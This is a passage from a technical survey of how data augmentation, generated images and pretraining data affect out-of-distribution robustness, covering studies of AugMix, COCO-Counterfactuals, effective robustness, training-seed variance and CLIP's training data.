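| Standard augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
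| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lost seven-eighths of its advantage, while AugMix lost 40%. The combination in the last row still had the lowest error on both sets. Five robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

The benefit also varied widely between the ten corruptions. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than standard augmentation.

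Mintun and colleagues partly answer their own objection. A simple alteration can protect against many complicated corruptions that resemble it, and adding dissimilar alterations does little harm, so a broad mixture is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. Geiping and colleagues' rotation experiment also suggests that augmentation can help without reproducing the test images, although a network may treat crops and rotations as similar because both are geometric changes.

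The objection does not overturn the finding that more clean photographs failed to make up for the lack of corrupted ones, but it does mean that an augmentation that works on one set of corruptions may do little on another. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out some dissimilar corruptions for a final test. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still a dominant approach to the problem.

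### Generated images and the photographs behind them

Text-to-image generators can add variety that crops and colour changes cannot, such as the same aeroplane in different surroundings. But a generator was trained on a vast number of other images, so it poses the same problem as a language model that writes edits. A source-matched control is easier to build when the generator's training data are public, because researchers can search those data for relevant photographs and train on them directly.

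Burg, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, introduced this comparison for diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They found that adapting the generator to the target data worked better than simpler ways of prompting it, but retrieving images from the generator's training data by nearest-neighbour search worked better still. The gap depends on how many real images one already has. With all of ImageNet, generated images matched retrieved ones.

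Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, extended the test to larger datasets. Earlier work had found that pictures generated for a task could be better training data than a much larger general collection. The generator had learned from that same collection, so its pictures couldn't contain more information about the collection than the collection itself did. The benefit could therefore have come from choosing relevant pictures rather than generating them.

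The researchers generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. For each class, such as a model of aircraft, a language model wrote captions and Stable Diffusion turned them into images. For the control, the researchers searched LAION-2B for images that had the class name in their captions or closely matched it in meaning. They filtered both sets in the same way and used each to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

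The table shows percent accuracy at identifying aircraft, after the researchers had fitted a new final layer to the benchmark's own training images.

| Fine-tuning data | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9 |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7 |
| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7 |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7 |

It took about 33 generated images to match one retrieved image. Adding 139,000 generated images gave a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 17.8 points for the same number of retrieved images. Without the retrieved images as a control, the smaller gain would have looked like good evidence for generation. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the result worse.

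Aircraft was also the only one of five tasks on which more generated images kept improving accuracy. On a texture task, accuracy rose up to 110,000 generated images and then fell. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, more generated images lowered accuracy when CLIP had to match pictures to class names without a new final layer.

The trouble is partly that generated images get details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number or arrangement of engines. To separate such errors from blur and other traces of the generator, the researchers added noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. Even slight processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, but moderately processed photographs, which kept the correct engines, were still much better training data than images generated from captions. This agrees with Howard and colleagues'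 finding that edited sentences did better than sentences written with less guidance from the seed.

Retrieval isn't always possible, since many generators have private training data. Geng and colleagues also mention a study in which generated medical images worked better than retrieved ones. But the generator had also been trained on real medical images, so retrieving only from LAION-2B did not give both methods the same source data.

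Geng and colleagues measured accuracy on standard benchmarks and left robustness to future work. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that generated images help more when a model is tested on corrupted or otherwise unusual pictures.

### Edited pairs of images and captions

In *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), Le, Lal and Howard made minimal edits to pictures and captions together. They started with captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and had a language model replace one noun. In "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand", for example, "remote" became "toy". They kept replacements that were related to the original noun but not too close to it in meaning.

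Stable Diffusion then generated a picture for each caption. Pictures generated separately might have shown different children in different rooms, so the researchers reused parts of the first picture's generation for the second. They made 100 pairs per caption and used CLIP to pick the pair whose change in pictures best matched the change in captions. The final dataset has 34,820 pictures, none of which is an altered photograph, because Stable Diffusion generated both pictures in each pair.

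Human annotators matched 73% of the pictures to the correct caption, and 67% of those made from an edited caption. But leaving out the mismatched pictures made little difference to training.

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on different mixtures and tested it on two OOD tasks. One was matching pictures and captions in Flickr30k, another photo collection, and the other was classifying pictures from six datasets. The scores are averages over 25 runs.

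| Training pairs | From COCO-Counterfactuals | Flickr30k | Six image datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.13 | 78.36 |
| 13,928 | 0% | 89.06 | 78.85 |
| 13,928 | 50% | 89.05 | 79.46 |
| 34,820 | 60% | 89.53 | 79.20 |
| 41,784 | 67% | 89.41 | 78.80 |

At equal size, the edited pairs gave no advantage on Flickr30k and a gain of 0.6 points on the six image datasets. The larger mixtures, which kept all the real pairs and added more generated ones, did slightly better on Flickr30k. However, no run matched their size using only real pairs, so the gain could come from size alone.

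Most of the 0.6 points comes from CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 66.7%. Accuracy on the other five datasets changed by less than half a point. The altered nouns matched CIFAR-100 labels in 3,446 edited pairs, far more than for any other dataset. Food101, a collection of food photographs, had only 28 matches, and accuracy on it fell below that of CLIP without fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between such matches and gains across the six datasets. The edited pairs may therefore have helped by supplying more pictures of relevant subjects, and generated pictures unrelated to each other or retrieved photographs could have done the same. Training on either alternative, with the same nouns, would show what the minimal contrast within each pair adds.

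On held-out pictures from COCO-Counterfactuals, the model trained on edited pairs scored 83.1, while the model trained on the same number of real pairs scored 77.0. As with the revised film reviews, this test favours the model trained on edited data.

### Generated images in 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still raise doubts about generated training images. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) warns that these images often differ from real ones in ways that can hurt a model's performance on new data if developers use them indiscriminately. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) investigates why modern generators are still unreliable sources of training data even though their images look good.

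*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) combines generated images with changes of visual style and reports a further improvement in robustness to corrupted images. It also reports finding no extensive earlier research on how generated images affect this robustness, and only hints of benefits on other OOD tests.

The evidence is much stronger for adversarial robustness, the ability to resist tiny changes an attacker makes to fool the model. According to the same 2025 work, all the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking for this kind of robustness, use generated data.

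In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a classifier to resist an attacker's tiny changes to images, using a diffusion model's internal representations as well as the images it generated. Adding the representations consistently improved adversarial robustness, and the two sources of information complemented each other. A diffusion model can therefore help a classifier in ways other than supplying additional images. But better resistance to these attacks doesn't establish better accuracy on photographs from a new source.

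## Choosing the test and the measure of robustness

Random flips and crops made image classifiers more accurate on CIFAR-10 but less accurate on CIFAR-10-C, so whether an augmentation looks helpful can depend on the choice of OOD test. It can also depend on the mix of labels in the test, the measure of robustness, and how researchers choose the model they report.

### The mix of labels in the test

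Kaushik and colleagues first used Amazon, Yelp and Twitter tests with unequal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts, then balanced them in a follow-up study. The table shows how many points higher each classifier scored when trained on 3,400 original and edited reviews than when trained on 3,400 original reviews. Each cell gives the difference on the unbalanced test first, then on the balanced one.

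| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 15.7, then 4.3 | 9.3, then 8.7 | 12.1, then 4.0 |
| SVM | 2.4, then 4.8 | 5.3, then 3.7 | 5.8, then 3.7 |
| BERT | 5.1, then 3.3 | 3.6, then 10.2 | 4.1, then 2.3 |

The edited set does better in every comparison, so the weak form of the claim still holds when the test changes. But the size of the advantage varies a lot, shrinking by almost three-quarters for naive Bayes on Amazon and nearly tripling for BERT on Twitter.

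A test's label mix matters because a classifier can be better at recognising one label than the other. If a share *q* of the test is favourable, then

accuracy = *q* · (accuracy on favourable texts) + (1 − *q*) · (accuracy on unfavourable texts)

Suppose one classifier correctly labels 90% of favourable reviews and 60% of unfavourable ones, and another correctly labels 70% and 80%. On a balanced test, both score 75%. If 80% of the reviews are favourable, the same two classifiers score 84% and 72%.

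Something like this may have happened with naive Bayes on Amazon. Balancing the test set raised the accuracy of the model trained on originals from 66.9% to 74.3% and lowered that of the model trained with edits from 82.6% to 78.6%, as if the two models were biased towards opposite labels. For BERT on Twitter, the model trained with edits stayed at about 83%, while the model trained on originals fell from 79.3% to 72.6%.

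Other details of the setup may also have changed. The two papers describe the same settings for naive Bayes and BERT, but new training runs can give different results, and balancing a test changes which texts are in it. The table leaves out a fourth classifier, an LSTM network, because its design changed between the studies. If papers reported accuracy separately for each label, readers could work out the overall accuracy for any mix of labels.

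### Effective robustness

A model can also do better on an OOD test just because it is better at the task overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the OOD test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the standard test to the OOD test, compared with 5 points for the first.

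To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define the effective robustness of a model *f* as

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the OOD test. The function β gives the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with that standard accuracy. The researchers estimated it by fitting a line to 78 ImageNet models trained without any special robustness technique.

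Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 67% on the OOD test, and those that score 90% typically score 81%. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the OOD test has an effective robustness of 75 − 67 = 8 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of 76 − 81 = −5 points.

A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse on the standard test, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes. The two measures can have opposite signs. Networks trained to resist an attacker's tiny changes to their inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of small differences between video frames. But ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than ResNet-50s trained normally.

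Blurred or noisy test images are a poor substitute for photographs from a new source. Across the models that weren't trained in the standard way, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. There are exceptions. For example, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

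### When OOD accuracy follows in-domain accuracy

Effective robustness is useful only if in-domain accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It plotted each model's in-domain accuracy against its OOD accuracy, using the probit scale on both axes. This scale converts accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

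On this scale, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The *R*², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.997 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2 (a re-creation of the same dataset), 0.990 for artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years.

Models trained on anywhere from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 fell on the same line relating in-domain accuracy to OOD accuracy. More data from the same source improved accuracy on both tests, but OOD accuracy rose no more than in-domain accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues found the same on ImageNetV2 when they cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32.

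Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Each class is a cloud of points in *d* dimensions. The new source multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also shifts them in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. The result requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. In the two-feature example with praise and horror vocabulary, this condition fails because the new source reverses a feature that the classifier relies on.

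Real data can also depart from the line. *R*² was only 0.44 when ordinary Gaussian noise was added to the CIFAR-10 test images, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images. Camelyon17 tests how well models detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy had accuracies on the new hospital's tissue ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Strong augmentation narrowed this range but didn't eliminate it.

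*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that OOD accuracy falls as in-domain accuracy rises. Without a stable line, β is unreliable and an effective robustness score means little.

### How the two measures can disagree

The NLI results in Kaushik and colleagues' first study show that a small edited set can do better on one measure and worse on the other. The table gives BERT's percent accuracy on original pairs and on pairs with revised hypotheses. The predictions come from a straight line fitted on the probit scale to the three models trained only on ordinary pairs.

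| Training pairs | Original test | Revised hypotheses | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 ordinary | 72.2 | 59.5 | 60.8 | −1.3 |
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 66.1 | 64.4 | +1.7 |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 74.3 | 74.7 | −0.4 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 69.6 | 61.6 | +8.0 |

Training on the 500,000 ordinary pairs gives 4.7 points higher raw accuracy on revised hypotheses than training on the edited set, but the edited set is 8.4 points ahead on effective robustness. The example shows that the two measures can rank the same datasets differently. It is weak evidence that editing improves robustness, because three models are too few for a reliable baseline and the edited set benefits from having the same editors as the test.

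The strong form of the claim is about raw accuracy, so it fails on this test. Among these models, the one trained on 500,000 pairs is the best choice for such data. Effective robustness instead shows whether editing does something that adding more of the ordinary data would not. If it does, adding the edits to the large set is worth trying.

Comparing a small augmented set with a large ordinary one by effective robustness alone is also somewhat unfair to the large set. Models trained on ordinary data define the baseline, so their effective robustness will be near zero however much data they have.

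### Luck in training

Two models trained on identical data can behave very differently on an OOD test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on the HANS examples that swap subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Min and colleagues' earlier result of 53% after adding 101 edited pairs is within the range that ordinary training can reach by luck, so a single run with that score would be no evidence that augmentation helped. Their result of 100% with 405 pairs is well above that range.

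These differences can reflect distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the models that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, or low-error regions of possible weights. It is almost impossible to tell from a model's MNLI score which group it belongs to.

Even in-domain results vary enough between training runs to matter. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large.

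If each method has *k* runs with standard deviation *σ*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is *σ*√(2/*k*). With five runs each, that is about 0.5 points for BERT-base and 1.4 for BERT-large. A 2-point gain would be fairly convincing for BERT-base but not for BERT-large. Many of the reported gains from edited data are between 1 and 2 points.

A larger test set would remove only part of this variation. The researchers estimate that with an unlimited test set, the standard deviation would fall to 0.21 points for BERT-base but only to 2.08 for BERT-large. The BERT-large runs therefore differ in quality, and only more runs will give a reliable average.

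### Tuning on the test

Researchers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. If they choose by looking at OOD test results, the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem for methods that train on several sources and are tested on another. They compare three ways of choosing a model:

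- Hold back some examples from each training source and choose the model that does best on them.
- Leave out one training source at a time, test on it, and choose the settings with the best average.
- Choose the model that does best on examples from the test source.

They call the last option an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. When they include it for reference, they allow each method only 20 settings and no early stopping.

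With careful tuning and no special method, ordinary training beat the best published results on four image datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Some of that gain probably came from using larger networks than most earlier studies did, but when a new method leads by a point or two, the baseline may equally have been poorly tuned.

Choosing a setting by its test score can inflate the reported result. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With BERT-base's standard deviation of 0.80, reporting that score adds about 1.5 points, little of which would carry over to new examples. In the MRPC experiment, the 15% of BERT-base runs that did best on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test.

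*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) points out that in-domain validation data contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so they can favour a model that relies on them. If the validation set for film reviews also links "horror" with unfavourable verdicts, a classifier will score higher on it for having learned that link. It would score lower on edited validation examples. A comparison in which only the augmented model has edited validation examples therefore mixes the benefit of better training data with that of better model selection. Giving both models the same validation set removes this difference in model selection.

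Tuning on the OOD tests raises scores less when there are several of them, since one choice of settings is unlikely to suit them all. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measured the possible leak of test information as the gap in performance between settings chosen on test data and settings chosen on in-domain data. The gap shrank as the number of test sources grew.

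### Test text in the pretraining data

IMDb, SNLI, MNLI and the Amazon and Yelp reviews have been public for years, so a language model pretrained on web text may already have seen some of the test examples. If its true accuracy is *a* and it has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the test, it will score

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

If a model's true accuracy is 80% and it has memorised a tenth of the test, it will score 82%. That 2-point difference is as large as many gains reported in the literature.

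Whether this creates a false advantage depends on which model was trained on the test examples. If the augmented model and its control start from the same pretrained model, both benefit, and the gap between them shrinks by the share *c*. With *c* at 10%, true accuracies of 84% and 80% become 85.6% and 82%. A generator trained on the test examples is a greater danger, because only the augmented model learns from its edits. Howard and colleagues' gain on SST-2 may be inflated for this reason, since their copies of GPT-2 had been trained on its test sentences.

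Pretraining data can also help when it contains no test examples. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. They suggest that ImageNet's greater variety of viewpoints may have helped with cameras in new places. A fair baseline for an augmented pretrained model is therefore a line fitted to unaugmented models with the same pretraining.

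### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Reporting OOD results separately for each kind of shift reveals differences that a single average would hide. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) trained driving models in a simulator built from recorded drives, then changed the type of place, season, weather, time of day or kind of traffic. Moving from the country to the city lowered success by about 31 points on average, as did moving from day to night. Light rain lowered it by about 7.

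Counting how many conditions have changed creates another problem. The table compares the percentage scores of two models trained on the same number of recorded drives, one using drives from dry summer days and the other using drives from snowy winter days.

| Training drives | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 65.5 | 50.0 | 36.3 | 52.4 |
| Winter | 98.0 | 49.1 | 40.5 | 50.9 |

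The summer model leads by 1.5 points overall, although it leads at only one of the three levels, two changes, and by just 0.9 points there. This could not happen if the levels were weighted the same way for both models, so the columns must cover different mixes of environments for each. For example, a snowy road with animals on it is one change away from the winter training set but several away from the summer one. The winter model's 98% therefore does not show that it would beat the summer model by 32 points on the same roads.

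Mallak and Maalouf report that going from 5 training drives to 14 raised OOD success by 11.8 points, but the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets were from summer, the gain was 4.8 points, less than half the apparent benefit of the extra data.

Their protocol follows several of the older recommendations by using matched routes and random seeds and correcting statistically for multiple comparisons. These practices apply to any kind of model, including current language models. Effective robustness is harder to apply because developers of commercial models often don't disclose their pretraining data, which makes it difficult to say what is in-domain or to find unaugmented models with the same history. Testing the model before any fine-tuning may be a useful addition, because in Stacey and colleagues' 2025 experiments both commercial models did best on the harder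 NLI tests without fine-tuning.

### Ruling out other explanations

Few studies can afford every control, but the table shows which comparison would exclude each rival explanation of a gain.

| Rival explanation | Comparison that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| More examples of any kind | The same number of unaugmented examples |
| More money | As many unaugmented examples as the same budget buys |
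| Longer training | The same number of training steps |
| Outside data or a generator's knowledge | New examples from the same generator, or examples retrieved from the same outside data |
| Any alteration of the seeds | Random changes to the same seeds that keep their labels |
| Harder examples | Unedited examples selected for difficulty in the same way |
| Familiarity with the editors' style | A test that neither the editors nor the original source produced |
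| The test's label mix | A balanced test, or accuracy for each label |
| Better accuracy everywhere | Effective robustness, reported with raw accuracy |
| A lucky run | Several runs of each model, with their spread |
| Better tuning | The same search and validation data for both models, and an untouched OOD test |
| Test text in pretraining data | A test written after the pretraining of both the model and the generator |

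## Large and varied pretraining data

The best case for quantity is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, over 300 times as many as the 1.2 million images in ImageNet. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a candle", and picks the closest match. Researchers can therefore run ImageNet's tests on CLIP without training it on ImageNet's labels.

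One version of CLIP recognises 63.4% of ImageNet's test photographs and 42.3% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a typical model trained on ImageNet that recognises 68% of the photographs recognises only about 14% of the drawings. Before CLIP, no training technique had produced similar gains on tests such as ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

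### Size, captions or the images themselves

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in more than the size of its training set. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions used in training, the text used at test time, and the contrastive training method.

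They ruled out size mainly by citing the earlier finding that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness. Those experiments used far fewer than 400 million images, but *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) points to CLIP models trained on 15 million web images or fewer, which follow the same trend as OpenAI's.

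To test the effect of training with captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained the same kind of image network on these images, once with the captions and once with ImageNet's class labels. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
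|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Class labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Class labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

On ImageNet, the model trained on captions scores between the two trained on labels. If captions made models more robust, it should score highest on the other tests, but it does so only on ObjectNet and scores lowest on ImageNet-Sketch. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions, raised ImageNet accuracy to 35.6% but didn't improve effective robustness.

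The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-like images and removing most of the language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD tests. CLIP trained on the same images with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the network achieved nearly all of CLIP's robustness without a language model.

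Changing the test-time texts didn't help either, nor did contrastive training on ImageNet. That leaves the choice of images as the explanation, and Fang and colleagues credit the images' greater variety. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the choice of images matters than that variety is the reason, because they never changed variety alone. The Flickr images could also have been more similar to the OOD test images. Captions still matter indirectly, since they let developers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

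### Six sources of captioned images

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP separately on six collections and compared their effective robustness.

| Collection | Where the images came from | Pairs, millions | Stood out on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | – |
| LAION | Web pages | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
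| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | – |
| Shutterstock | Shutterstock | 15.5 | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch |

No collection was best on every test. All six followed the same trend on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. Shutterstock includes vector illustrations, which may explain its lead on sketches. The carefully curated Wikipedia images did not lead on any test. "Quality" in the paper's title therefore means something close to resemblance to the test, so a collection's quality depends on the test.

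Combining collections didn't make CLIP more robust than training on the best single collection. When Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION, its effective robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either one. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same trend. A model trained on an equal mixture of all six collections was less robust on each test than one trained on the best single collection for that test.

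Averaging the outputs of models trained separately on each collection gave the same trend as training one model on the mixture. Developers can therefore estimate how robust a model trained on a mixture will be before they train it.

### Why mixing gives an intermediate result

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a linear model. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and a list of features

*x* = *yθ* + noise

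where *θ* is a direction that depends on the source. Training on a source gives a classifier that points roughly along its *θ*. Let the ordinary test have direction *θ*₁ and a ratio of signal to noise *ρ*₁, and let the OOD test have *θ*₂ and *ρ*₂. On the probit scale, where accuracies tend to fall on a line, the slope of that line is

cos(*θ*₂, *θ*) · *ρ*₂ / (cos(*θ*₁, *θ*) · *ρ*₁)

The number of training examples does not affect the line that relates in-distribution accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy. More data from the same source moves a model along that line, and only data from a different source changes it.

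A mixture's direction is a weighted average of its sources' directions, so its slope lies between theirs. Suppose two sources have equally strong signals and a cosine of 0.8 with the ordinary test, but one has a cosine of 0.2 with the OOD test and the other has 0.6. If the two tests are equally noisy, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.75, and an equal mixture has a slope of 0.5. A model with 84% accuracy on the ordinary test then has an OOD accuracy of 60% if trained on the first source, 77% if trained on the second and 69% if trained on the mixture.

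This result is about effective robustness, though, and a mixture can still give higher raw accuracy than either source. With unlimited training data, accuracy on a test in this model is Φ(*ρ* · cosine), where Φ converts back from the probit scale. (The paper's formula for accuracy omits the noise in the test examples and so rises to 100%, but the slope is unaffected.) If two sources each have a cosine of 0.5 with the OOD test, and their remaining parts are at right angles to each other, mixing them shrinks those parts and raises the cosine to 0.63. If *ρ* is 2, accuracy rises from 84% to 90%.

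"Dilution" is therefore not always a reason to avoid combining data. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones. This works if the developer knows roughly what the model will face. A developer who doesn't know that might reasonably prefer a mixture that is never the worst choice.

The same model may explain why filtering can help. LAION includes only image-caption pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as similar enough. If the filtering model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data, filtering moves the slope towards the filtering model's but not past it. Part of the gain comes from what the filtering model learned from other data, so a small filtered dataset needs a source-matched control, as machine-written edits do.

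### Removing similar images

A collection of web images may include pictures very similar to those in the OOD tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of sketches with a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

They tested whether such images explained CLIP's success by removing them and retraining. They started with about 200 million LAION images, having removed near-duplicates within LAION with little loss of accuracy. For each test image, they used another CLIP model's internal representations to find the closest ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that ImageNet image was. They also added ImageNet's training images, so that both datasets would be equally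 close to the test images.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 201 million images | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Without 8.3 million similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Without 12.4 million similar to any of six tests | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by about 5 points but stayed roughly 30 points above the level expected from an ImageNet model. Close matches to the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

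The same study produced a set of 100 million images that worked about as well as the 200 million. The researchers chose these images for their similarity to six ImageNet-based tests, which amounts to tuning on those tests, so the results on them are weak evidence for quality over quantity.

### Removing a whole visual style

Deleting sketches that resemble the test's sketch of a dog can leave sketches of cats, and other drawings of dogs, in the training data. A later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), estimated that renditions (drawings, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures) still made up at least 6.4% of the last training set in the table, or about 12 million images.

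They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. Set to 98% precision, the classifiers yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table shows CLIP's average percent accuracy on the cleaned test sets. Every training set has about 57 million images.

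| Training data | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it was less than half as accurate on them as when it was trained on a random sample of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found roughly the same relative loss for datasets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs didn't make up for the missing style.

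The two studies are consistent if CLIP can combine a style learned from some objects with objects learned from photographs. To recognize a sketch of a particular dog, it would need many drawings in its training data, but not one of that dog. Doing well on new drawings would then be a real ability, but ImageNet-Sketch is not an OOD test for CLIP in the way it is for a model trained almost entirely on photographs.

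Drawings don't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ObjectNet and other tests made of photographs, CLIP trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. That robustness could come from varied viewpoints and backgrounds in the training photographs. Nobody has yet tested this by removing that variety, as this study did with drawings, and it would be much harder to define what to remove.

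The best ratio of renditions to natural images is unclear, because the paper's text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. In a separate experiment, the researchers added renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests.

### Scale in newer image models

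Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their "attacks" are mostly visible changes, such as geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic styles, instead of the tiny changes usually meant by the term. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify a picture of a kind it normally got right. Averaged over six types of change, the trend was

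failure rate in percent = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

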